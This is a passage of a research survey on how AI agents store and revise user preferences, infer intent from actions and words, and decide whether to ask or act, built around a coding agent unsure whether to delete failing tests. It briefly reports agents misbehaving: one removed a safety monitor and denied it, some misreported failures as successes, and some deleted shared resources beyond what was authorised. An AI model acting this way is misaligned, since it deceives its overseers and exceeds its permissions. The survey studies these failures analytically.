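Choosing memories before seeing the task also works badly. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries in advance. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. He suggests always loading a small index with pointers to detailed notes. For the developer, the index might list "size of changes" and "deleting tests", so the agent knows there are notes to look up.

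An agent may retrieve the correct information and still not act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found that, in the hardest tier, they acted on the correct, latest value in only 30 of the 55 episodes where the retrieved text included it. Better retrieval hardly changed this proportion. Someone who finds a correct note in the file therefore can't assume that the agent will follow it.

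### When a preference changes

An agent that only adds notes ends up with contradictions. Both "prefers short reports" and "prefers long reports" will match a request for a report, and the outdated note looks just as relevant as the current one. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this harms performance, using 50 random streams of 160 tasks each in which an initially reliable tool choice later became wrong. During the full reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, succeeded on 21.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory.

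Replacing old entries with new ones did not help in that test. The replacement method updated an entry only after a success, and an agent that follows an outdated entry rarely has one. TEPA, the researchers' own method, reached 95.0 per cent by taking contradicted entries out of use and archiving them. It gives every observation a key, such as "report length", and a value, such as "short". For each entry it counts the observations that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*f*), and estimates how likely the entry is still to hold:

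*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires an entry when *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. In the developer's reports, eight observations support the entry "prefers short" and seven contradict it, so *q* is 9/17, or 0.53, and the entry stays. The long-run average hides the change, as the pooled utility gap did. But TEPA also retires an entry whose recent success rate falls below 0.34, and five long reports in a row bring that rate to zero.

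The researchers ran a separate stream in which new feedback contradicted a stored user profile. After the reversal, append-only memory scored 13.8 per cent, no memory scored 83.7 per cent, and a version of TEPA that tested new entries before adopting them scored 87.2 per cent. Over the whole stream, however, that version was statistically indistinguishable from no memory. For preferences, the method removed the harm of an outdated profile but was not shown to be better than keeping no profile.

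In both kinds of stream, fixed programs made the decisions instead of a language model, which isolates the effect of memory but leaves out a language model's ability to notice a contradiction. The programs also received clean keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the keys in the tool-choice test, TEPA's score during the reversal fell from 95.0 to 77.7 per cent. An agent that has to decide whether "keep it brief" and "I need the details" concern the same preference will get some keys wrong. When a language model answered questions about plainly stated facts, simple replacement and TEPA both scored 89.0 per cent, while append-only memory scored 58.3.

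In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o as the agent and simulated the users. Forty users gave household tasks to a robot, and twenty shopped online. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. After the preferences changed, the agents were trained and tested again. Some agents could ask questions before acting, some received corrections after mistakes, and some had both. The figures are percentages of test tasks completed correctly.

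| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory with questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory with corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory with both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, after preferences changed, an agent with memory that could ask questions but received no corrections did worse than an agent without memory. Once it had a confident note about a preference, it did not ask about it again, so it never learned that the note was out of date. Corrections avoided this problem because the agent received them whether or not it was uncertain. In the shopping tasks, however, the agent with memory and questions still did much better than the one without memory, so an outdated record is not always worse than none.

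The researchers also prove that an agent that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake each time a preference changes, provided its instructions are otherwise unambiguous. An agent that is never corrected can keep making mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action, and the simulated users gave such a correction when the agent erred. A real developer might shorten an overlong report without telling the agent, which could then learn from the edit only if it noticed it.

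Overwriting the old preference also causes problems. In *PACMI* (2026), a language model that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42 per cent of questions about earlier values correctly, because it had erased the record of them. *AMBER* (2026) found a related problem in web agents. When agents overwrote their memory at each step, a website's error message was still there by the fourth step in only 4.5 per cent of runs. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that kept adding to their memory. The agent should therefore keep old entries for reference but mark them as superseded, so that ordinary retrieval skips them.

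A date or version label on an entry may not be enough to make an agent doubt it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six language models on tools that had silently changed. Agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results and reported failures as successes. When the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Version labels did not reliably fix this, but checking the result did, though it required extra calls to the model. For the developer's preferences, the nearest equivalent is to watch what the developer does with the finished work, such as whether they restore a test that the agent deleted.

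Anthropic has its models review their memory between sessions, a process it calls "dreaming". *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes a Claude model that recorded the wrong location for a building in the video game Pokémon Red and kept going in circles. During the review, the model compared its note with the original log, found the mistake and rewrote the note, which was possible only because the log still existed.

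The same research compared what different models chose to keep while playing. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, accumulated 413 files and earned one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept about ten files of plans and tested rules and earned four. Claude Fable 5 is also much more capable, so tidier notes alone can't explain its success. Questions about game locations also have correct answers that the log may contain, whereas a log of the developer's requests may not be enough to determine what they prefer.

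### Forgetting, and what people can see and change

AAIF points out that the content of a deleted conversation can survive in a profile, a summary or a memory that other agents share. If the developer deletes the message "don't delete anything", the note the agent derived from it has to be deleted too. Such notes are easier to find if each one links to the evidence behind it. A preference trained into a model's weights is harder to remove, because there is no entry to delete.

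Claude illustrates how much control a current assistant gives people over this record. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, on 10 July 2026 the company replaced Claude's daily memory summary with individual, categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans. In organisations, administrators control whether it is available, and each user has to turn it on. Chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, share one memory.

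People can open a list of short files in the settings and read, edit or delete each one. They can also pause or reset memory, but Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* warns that a reset is permanent. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. People who allow Claude to store these subjects see a notice each time it saves something about one of them. Even with that setting on, Claude does not store government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

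Some controls limit what is remembered, or where it applies, before an error occurs. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) describes a separate memory for each project and incognito chats that leave nothing in memory. Project memory would stop a rule about tests in one codebase from being applied to another, but it would also stop a general preference for small changes from carrying over.

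Anthropic's announcement gives an example of a useful memory: Claude knows how a user's manager likes updates written. The user can inspect and correct that entry, but the manager cannot, because it is in someone else's account. The announcement does not mention any way to see which conversation an entry came from. The memory files also do not show what the model infers during a conversation and holds only in its activations.

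Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform get a fuller history. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so a developer can trace what the agent wrote and restore an earlier state. Correcting a false note about someone therefore does not erase the earlier wording.

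## Inferring what the person wants from words and actions

The coding agent's notes may record that this developer likes small changes, but the agent can't learn from them whether "clean up the failing tests" means repairing or deleting the tests this time. It has to infer that from the wording, what the developer has been doing, and what people usually mean by such requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how far they want their models to take this kind of inference.

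### How far to go beyond the literal request

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. An agent that deletes every failing test misses the unstated standard that the program should work. If it redesigns an export feature while repairing it, it makes a decision that belongs to the developer.

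OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement, argues that models which take more consequential actions must understand people's intentions, because instructions will not cover every situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns equally against a model that only follows instructions literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the Spec, the model may consider how the person would respond to information they have overlooked, and may raise it with them, for example by suggesting that they might regret sending an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, an agent that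 expects the developer to agree to a deletion should make the case for it and wait for an answer.

The revised Spec has a new subsection on evidence from memories, past conversations and tools. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, the model should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If the developer has written "keep all tests", the agent must follow that instruction even if the developer's past behaviour suggests they prefer deletion. When the situation is unclear or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In the Spec's example, an agent that automatically pays the user's bills checks with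 them when a payee's bank details have changed.

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the user's files. That version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks, but the revision groups them as failures that come from the model. Mowshowitz would keep them separate, and the developer's case supports him. Better inference would help an agent that deletes tests because it misread the request, but not one that understood the request and deleted the wrong file by accident.

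Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance on hard cases. The request about the tests is a hard case, because both readings are ordinary and neither document ranks them. Both documents also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, points out that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

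### Working backwards from actions to goals

Suppose the developer opened the project's list of removed features just before writing the request. Someone who wants to delete obsolete tests has a good reason to open that list, while someone who wants repairs would more naturally open the failing code. Inverse planning turns this intuition into a calculation. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked them to judge where it was heading. A model that rated each possible destination by how sensible it made the path closely predicted their judgements.

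The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was beforehand with how well it explains the action:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

To find P(action | goal), the agent needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to choose actions that serve their goal but do not always choose the best. If *U* is how useful an action is for a goal, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(β × *U*):

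P(action | goal) = exp(β × *U*(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × *U*(*a*, goal))

The sum runs over every action *a* that the person could have taken. β is how rational the agent assumes the person to be. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model fitted to the developer's choices between short and long reports.

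Let opening the list be worth 1 if the goal is deletion and 0 if it is repair, and let opening the failing code have the reverse values. With β = 1, a developer who wants deletion opens the list with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and one who wants repair does so with probability 0.27. The agent weights these by its prior probabilities of 0.3 for deletion and 0.7 for repair:

P(delete | list) = (0.3 × 0.73) / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) = 0.54

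With β = 3, the two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the same click raises the probability of "delete" from 0.30 to 0.90. The two agents start from the same prior and see the same click, but one would regard the question as open and the other as nearly settled, only because they differ in how reliably they expect people to open the useful file.

The effect of β is easier to see in odds. The odds of deletion start at 3 to 7, and each observation multiplies them by exp(β × *d*), where *d* is the difference in the action's usefulness between the two goals. One click at β = 3 therefore counts as much as three independent clicks at β = 1. Repeated clicks often aren't independent, though, and a developer who opens the list, is interrupted, and opens it again has not supplied two pieces of evidence.

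β and the utilities appear only as a product, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. An agent cannot learn both from choices alone. It needs a fixed scale for the utilities and some past cases in which it later learned the goal. If the developer opened the more useful file first in nine of ten such cases, β is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the click on the list raises the probability of "delete" to 0.79. Without that history, β is a guess, and the agent should check whether its conclusion holds for other plausible values. Here, deletion is the more likely goal only if β is above 0.85.

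The agent can add evidence from words in the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used a language model to estimate how likely a person with a particular plan would be to give a particular instruction. They multiplied this estimate by the probability of the person's movements. In simulated tasks, their system inferred goals more accurately than either inverse planning from actions alone or the language model GPT-4V.

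Suppose the developer adds that half of these tests check things the team dropped, and the language model estimates that this remark is four times as likely from someone who wants deletion as from someone who doesn't. At β = 1, the probability of "delete" rises from 0.54 to 0.82. The agent should not count the original request again, because the prior of 0.3 already reflects its wording. The developer's choice of words also depends on what they expect of the agent, which a later section covers.

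### How language-model agents track the person

A language model can supply a rough list of the goals a developer might have and rough utilities for the files they might open, neither of which anyone has written down in full. One approach is to write hypotheses as sentences and test them by prediction. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), by Cross, Xiang and colleagues, a language-model agent proposed descriptions of another player's strategy in several multiplayer games. It used each description to predict what the player would do next, raised the score of those that predicted well, and proposed new ones when none did well enough. The agent generally outperformed earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

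For the tests, the agent might write down "wants the export feature working by Friday" and "wants the leftovers of dropped features gone". If the first is true, the developer will probably edit or run the export code soon. If the second is true, they will probably remove more export files. Their next few actions will favour one sentence over the other, and the developer can read and correct both, which they could not do with a value of β. But the other players in those games repeated their strategies many times, so the agent had plenty of behaviour to check its predictions against. A developer may take only two or three relevant actions before the work has to start.

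Another approach uses a separate model to track the user. In *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes code while a smaller partner agent models the developer. The partner infers the developer's goals, constraints and preferences from instructions and earlier sessions, keeps them in a lasting memory, and advises the coding agent. For instance, before the coding agent changes the export tests, the partner might tell it that this developer has removed tests only after confirming that a feature was dropped.

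On a benchmark that supplied earlier sessions and a simulated user, ToM-SWE completed 59.7 per cent of tasks, against 18.1 per cent for OpenHands, an established coding agent. Zhou, Chen and colleagues designed that benchmark to reward knowledge of the user, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in ordinary coding work. The gap also reflects both the benefit of remembering earlier sessions and the benefit of inferring something from them. In a three-week study, professional developers found ToM-SWE useful 86 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that the advice was worth having, though developers can find advice useful even if the inference behind it is wrong.

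An agent that works alongside someone also has to know which part of the job the person is doing. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) models this on two levels. At the upper level, each agent infers which subtask its partner has taken on, such as chopping tomatoes in a simulated kitchen. At the lower level, it plans its own movements around what the partner will do next. The agent infers the subtask from the partner's movements, a method called inverse planning. For example, a partner walking towards the tomatoes is probably going to chop them. Agents using this method coordinated well even with unfamiliar partners, and their inferences about what others intended resembled those of human observers. These agents were not language models, but a coding agent also has to infer its partner's subtask and plan around it. If the developer has started to edit the export module, the agent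 should infer that they have taken that subtask and work on other failures, however it interprets "clean up".

### Experiments on unclear instructions

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether language models can infer a goal from an unclear instruction and then act on it. In its grid world, a person needs to reach a gem behind locked doors of various colours, and an agent helps by fetching keys. The agent sees where the person walks and reads one instruction. In one scenario, the person stands by a red door and says "Give me a red key for this door?" But two red doors block the way to the gem, so a helpful agent brings two keys.

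The researchers wrote 20 scenarios. The instruction was clear in eight, left out something necessary in six, and had more than one reading in six. The agent, Tomcat, ran on three language models with two prompts. The shorter prompt explained the game and the solutions to two problems. The longer one gave seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and added extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wanted even when the instruction was unclear. Fifty-two science and engineering students each played the agent in ten scenarios, with the same information as the shorter prompt. The figures below are percentages.

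| Agent | Goal inferred, shorter prompt | Goal inferred, longer prompt | Best actions, shorter prompt | Best actions, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 55 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 | 30 | 51 |
| Students | 80 | not tested | 86 | not tested |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students at inferring the goal. They did worse when given only the information the students had, though for DeepSeek-R1 the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models typically erred by taking the instruction literally. When asked to "unlock this red door", they often ignored a blue door that also stood between the person and the gem. The longer prompt added both examples and rules, so the experiment can't show which helped. Because each scenario counts for five percentage points, only GPT-4o's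 improvement in inferring the goal was statistically significant. All three models tested are much less capable than current ones.

DeepSeek-R1 inferred the goal more often with the longer prompt, but its actions did not improve. In the scenario with two red doors, it fetched only the nearer key under both prompts and wrongly claimed that walls blocked access to the other key.

Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o's scores imply that it labelled all 20 instructions unclear, and with the longer prompt it still mislabelled five of the eight clear ones. An agent that used such labels to decide when to ask questions would ask far too often.

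The students also made mistakes. In the hardest scenario, the person asked for "the red key" while walking towards a blue key. There were two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. The person's movement suggested that they would open the blue door themselves and needed the accessible red key. Only 56 per cent of the students who saw this scenario inferred the goal. An agent should not be confident about a request that people misread almost half the time.

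In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how the work proceeds, such as how often an agent should ask for confirmation. They defined 31 preference settings and gave one at a time to a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, which had to reveal the preference through behaviour without stating it. For example, a user who liked a fast pace might put the whole task into a single message. The researchers took the tasks from an existing test of tool use and made them less specific so that agents could handle them in different ways.

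The agent's interactions with the user also counted as tool calls. Some explained what the agent was doing without stopping the work, while others paused it for a confirmation or an answer. Because these interactions counted as calls, the researchers could compare the agent's actions with the sequence of calls that each preference implied. Four models each attempted the tasks with generic instructions, and also with an instruction to infer the user's preferences from a sample of past interaction that contained implicit feedback.

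Average alignment with the user's preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most, from 3.14 to 4.15, and Kimi K2 the least, from 3.32 to 3.46. Overall ratings of the interaction improved by 7.6 per cent, and all four models made more accurate tool calls. The models adapted most easily to preferences about transparency, such as how much detail of each tool call to show. Preferences about initiative and about handling errors were harder, perhaps because they affect the whole course of the work. The developer's case falls in this harder group, since whether to delete tests without asking is a question of initiative.

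The four models under test also served as the judges. A single judge's ratings were not very reliable, but the average of all four was much more reliable (about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). Five volunteers who rated 20 interactions agreed fairly well with the averaged scores for preference alignment (a correlation of 0.75). The main uncertainty is how much of the improvement came from the history and how much from the instruction to use it, because the agents received both together. Real developers may also reveal their preferences less consistently than a simulated user with a single preference to express.

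### Settling on an early assumption

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. Across 15 language models, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models did nearly as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did not cause the loss.

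The models guessed at missing details early, wrote a full answer, and then patched it as new details arrived. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between good and bad attempts on the same task more than doubled. In Bayesian terms, an agent that commits to "repair" after the first message has set the probability of deletion to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by whatever comes later, so the probability stays at zero even after a remark that the export feature is gone. The developer can recognise this failure when the agent keeps adding to its first solution, for instance by repairing another export function each time it receives new information about the feature.

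Laban and colleagues tried repeating everything the user had said, either at each turn or once at the end. Both methods recovered only part of the loss, presumably because the model's own early answers were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise people to start again with all their requirements in one message. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) automates a similar step by having a separate model draw on past interactions to rewrite the user's scattered messages as one explicit instruction before the assistant starts work. This reduced the loss across several models. However, the rewriting model could also misinterpret the messages and put a wrong guess into the instruction, where the developer may never see it.

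PrefIx offers some later evidence on drift. Its judges rated how well agents kept to the user's goal during longer tasks, and the four models averaged between 3.99 and 4.67 out of 5 even without the interaction history. But the simulated users had a settled task from the start, so these scores don't show how the agents would cope with a developer who doesn't mention the crucial fact until the fifth message.

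### Reading a mistake as a wish

The agent in the worked example would have raised the probability of "delete" to 0.90 at β = 3 even if the developer had opened the list of removed features by clicking the wrong tab. A simple correction is to assume that, say, one action in five is a slip that lands on either file with equal probability. A developer who wants repair then opens the list with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.14, and the click raises "delete" only to 0.73. If the developer closes the list after two seconds and opens the failing code, an agent that recognises the pattern as a slip should give the first click almost no weight.

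A developer can make a mistake by following a sensible plan that fails, or by acting on a false belief, such as that the team has dropped the export feature when it is only on hold. A lower β, which models mistakes as random, does not capture this, because the developer's actions are consistent with each other and only the belief behind them is wrong.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) addressed failed plans in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modeled a person as someone who plans a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again, which can lead to dead ends. The model infers which goal and which limited planning process together would have produced the person's actions. In simulated tasks it inferred goals correctly even from failures and backtracking, and it did better than standard methods that assume noisy but otherwise good choices. To handle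 false beliefs, the agent would also have to infer what the developer thinks is true. It could then report that the feature is on hold instead of deleting its tests.

There is less evidence that language-model agents can do this. Saad and colleagues deliberately left out instructions that rested on false information, so they never tested Tomcat with a person who was mistaken about the situation. The Model Spec's advice to consider how a user would respond to overlooked facts applies here, but an agent can follow it only if it notices that a fact has been overlooked.

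### When the true goal is not on the list

The developer may have a goal other than repair or deletion, such as setting the tests aside until after Friday's release. Suppose they open the release calendar, which is worth 0 for both repair and deletion. With three files to choose from and β = 3, this action has a probability of only 0.05 under either goal. But Bayes' rule compares the goals only with each other, and both explain the action equally badly, so their probabilities stay at 0.70 and 0.30 and give no sign that the agent has misunderstood.

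If the agent had given "postpone" a prior probability of 0.05, and the calendar were worth 1 for that goal, the same click would have raised that probability to 0.51. Giving an unlikely goal even a small prior probability can therefore change the inference a lot, but someone has to think of the goal first. Language models have an advantage because they can propose new hypotheses while they work. *Hypothetical Minds* does this whenever its existing hypotheses predict badly.

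*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) offers a remedy that works even if nobody thinks of the right goal. It considers people who push a robot arm to correct its movement, sometimes for reasons the robot cannot represent. An ordinary learner fits each push to one of its known objectives. The paper's method estimates β along with the objective, so if a push makes little sense under any known objective, the robot infers that its model does not explain this person and learns less from the push. In a study with a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

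The coding agent can do the same. Suppose it initially considers β = 3 and β = 0 equally likely, where β = 0 means that the listed goals don't explain the developer's actions at all. After the calendar click, the probability of β = 0 rises to 0.88. If the developer then opens the list of removed features, the probability of "delete" rises only to 0.37, whereas an agent sure of β = 3 would raise it to 0.90. The agent that considered both values still doesn't know that the developer wants to postpone, but it is much less likely to delete the tests than the agent sure of β = 3.

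Sometimes no list of goals could include the right one, because the developer hasn't yet decided whether to keep the export feature. They may have written "clean up" without considering what should happen to its tests. The agent can't infer a decision they haven't made from the files they open, but it can tell them which tests the decision would affect.

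## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

After one click on the list of removed features, the coding agent put the probability that the developer wants deletion at 0.54, assuming β = 1. Deletion is now the more likely goal, but deleting may still be the wrong choice because a mistaken deletion does more damage than a mistaken repair. The agent can also ask the developer or wait for more evidence.

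### The value of each option

The classic rule for this choice dates from 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the system may take the next step. A text classifier estimated the probability *p* that the person wanted this help, and the program compared the expected utility of its options. For acting, this is:

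EU(act) = *p* × *U*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(act, not wanted)

Similar calculations give the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing. With typical values, the best choice is to do nothing when *p* is low, ask when it is in the middle and act when it is high. The thresholds between these choices depend on the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the person is in a hurry, going without help does more harm, and a lower *p* is enough to justify acting.

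Suppose that, for the developer's tests, the right action scores 10 points, a wrong deletion −20 and a wrong repair −5, and that asking a question subtracts 1 point.

| Option | Developer wants deletion | Developer wants repair | Expected value at P(delete) = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −20 | −3.8 |
| Repair | −5 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Repairing is a better choice than deleting, even though the developer more likely wants deletion. Asking is better than either, provided that the developer knows the answer and the agent follows it.

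Deleting without asking is the better choice only if 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is more than 9, the value of asking, so *p* must be above 0.967. If the developer is in a meeting and a question subtracts 4 instead of 1, asking is worth only 6 and the threshold falls to 0.867. The agent that assumed β = 3 reached 0.90 from the same click, so it should ask in the first case and delete in the second. An agent that guesses β too high could therefore delete the tests because of one click.

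Repairing without asking is safer than deleting without asking. If the penalty for asking is 1, repairing straight away is better than asking once the probability that the person wants a repair is above 0.933. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the person wants a repair should start work, while one that is 95 per cent sure the person wants a deletion should ask. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 per cent sure" would let both agents act without asking.

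### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compute it for a question *q* by averaging over the possible answers:

VoI(*q*) = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent should ask if the value of the question exceeds the burden of asking it. Here the value is 10 − 1.9, or 8.1. A question has no value if every answer, however informative, would lead to the same action. For example, asking who wrote the export feature is useless if the agent would repair the code regardless.

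The same calculation applies to waiting. Suppose the agent waits to see which file the developer opens next. At β = 1, opening the list again would raise the probability of "delete" to 0.76, and opening the failing code would lower it to 0.30. The best action would then be worth 2.8 or 5.5, which averages about 4.1. Waiting for one more click is therefore worth about 2.2, before subtracting any penalty for the delay, and it beats asking only if the penalty for asking is more than 5.9.

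Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate the answers in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. But when they raised the penalty for asking a question far enough in one game, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The method was asking questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. Poor probability estimates may partly explain this, because the models' estimates were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for diagnosing diseases.

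### Acting first when the step can be undone

A wrong deletion is worth −20 only if nobody restores the tests. The agent could instead delete them on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the project, and show the developer the change before it takes effect. If the developer wanted repair, they would reject the change and the agent would repair the code. If this correction reduces the value by 2, a wrong deletion is worth 8, and acting first is worth 0.54 × 10 + 0.46 × 8 = 9.08, slightly more than asking.

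If *k* is the value lost to a correction and *c* the value lost to a question, acting first is better when (1 − *p*) × *k* is less than *c*. This holds only if the developer notices the mistake. If they overlook one wrong deletion in ten, and each overlooked deletion loses the full 20, the value of acting first drops to 7.8 and the agent should ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that makes this comparison. It proposes several things the user might mean, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and then asks or acts, depending on which is worth more. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer was final, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were allowed,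 REVOIR asked fewer questions and its combined number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for the other methods. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and real users may correct mistakes less reliably than simulated ones.

An agent can also do part of the job. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the person. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help because the person can build on it and has little to undo. The coding agent could repair the tests that fail because of an obvious fault and ask about the export tests before changing them.

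### Asking now for a later task

A question may be worth asking even if the current task doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent will later have to clean up tests while the developer is asleep, and that knowing the developer's policy on dropped features would then be worth 8.1. Asking about the policy today is worth 0.3 × 8.1, or about 2.4, which outweighs the burden of asking.

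Current agents rarely do this. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The users revealed a preference only if the agent asked about it. After a series of everyday tasks, the user went offline and the agent had to handle new tasks that each depended on one of the preferences.

Eight models completed between 15.0 and 23.7 per cent of the later tasks correctly. When the researchers gave them the relevant preference, the models completed between 82.5 and 96.7 per cent, so the tasks were not too hard. The scores without it were low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent would tend to get wrong without knowing the preference.

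When told that they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight agents still hardly asked. When told to ask once per session, seven did, but only 6 to 10 per cent of their questions matched a hidden preference. Neither instruction recovered more than 15.5 per cent of the gap. The agents usually applied the preferences they discovered, so the main difficulty was choosing what to ask. Some of the questions that matched none might have been useful with a real person, whose preferences would not be limited to a fixed list.

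The coding agent has an advantage over these agents because it can find questions to ask in its own work. If it comes across tests for a dropped feature, it can ask whether the developer wants such tests deleted in general, then record the answer and which cases it covers.

### Taking the initiative with a particular person

The value of an agent's action also depends on how the person responds to it. If the agent takes over a job and the developer immediately takes it back, both lose time. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues studied this in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), using a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. Neither knows for certain which squares are slippery. The robot can obey a move, refuse it or make a different one, and the person can accept or oppose what it does.

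In a study with 30 people, the robot's interventions improved the team's results, especially when it took control, but people differed in which kind of intervention they preferred. The researchers then built a robot that estimates how likely its partner is to accept its interventions. The robot updates this estimate after each intervention and uses it to simulate the outcome of intervening. The estimate would be 0.67 after three accepted interventions out of four if it were calculated with the formula that TEPA applies to stored notes.

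In a second study, with 28 new participants, teams with this adaptive robot performed better than teams with the comparison robots, and people trusted it more. Both differences were statistically significant. The studies were small, and the robot, playing a game on an eight-by-eight grid, got feedback far more quickly than a coding agent gets it from a developer. Still, the results support estimating each person's response separately, because no single style of intervention suited everyone.

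Waiting before making a suggestion can also help the person think. *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* (Natarajan, 2025) summarises two earlier studies, with 195 people in total, in which delaying an agent's suggestions made people less likely to over-rely on them.

### Wanting something and permitting it

At *p* = 0.99, deleting the tests is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9, so the expected-utility rule favours deletion. But a high probability that the developer would like the tests gone is not permission to delete them. The tests may even belong to another team, and then the developer cannot give that permission. Permission determines which actions the agent may consider, and the estimated wish helps it choose among them. Conversely, a developer may let the agent delete any file in a project but want this particular test repaired.

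Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case similar to the developer's. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete matching branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Anthropic's automated check is meant to block both actions. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

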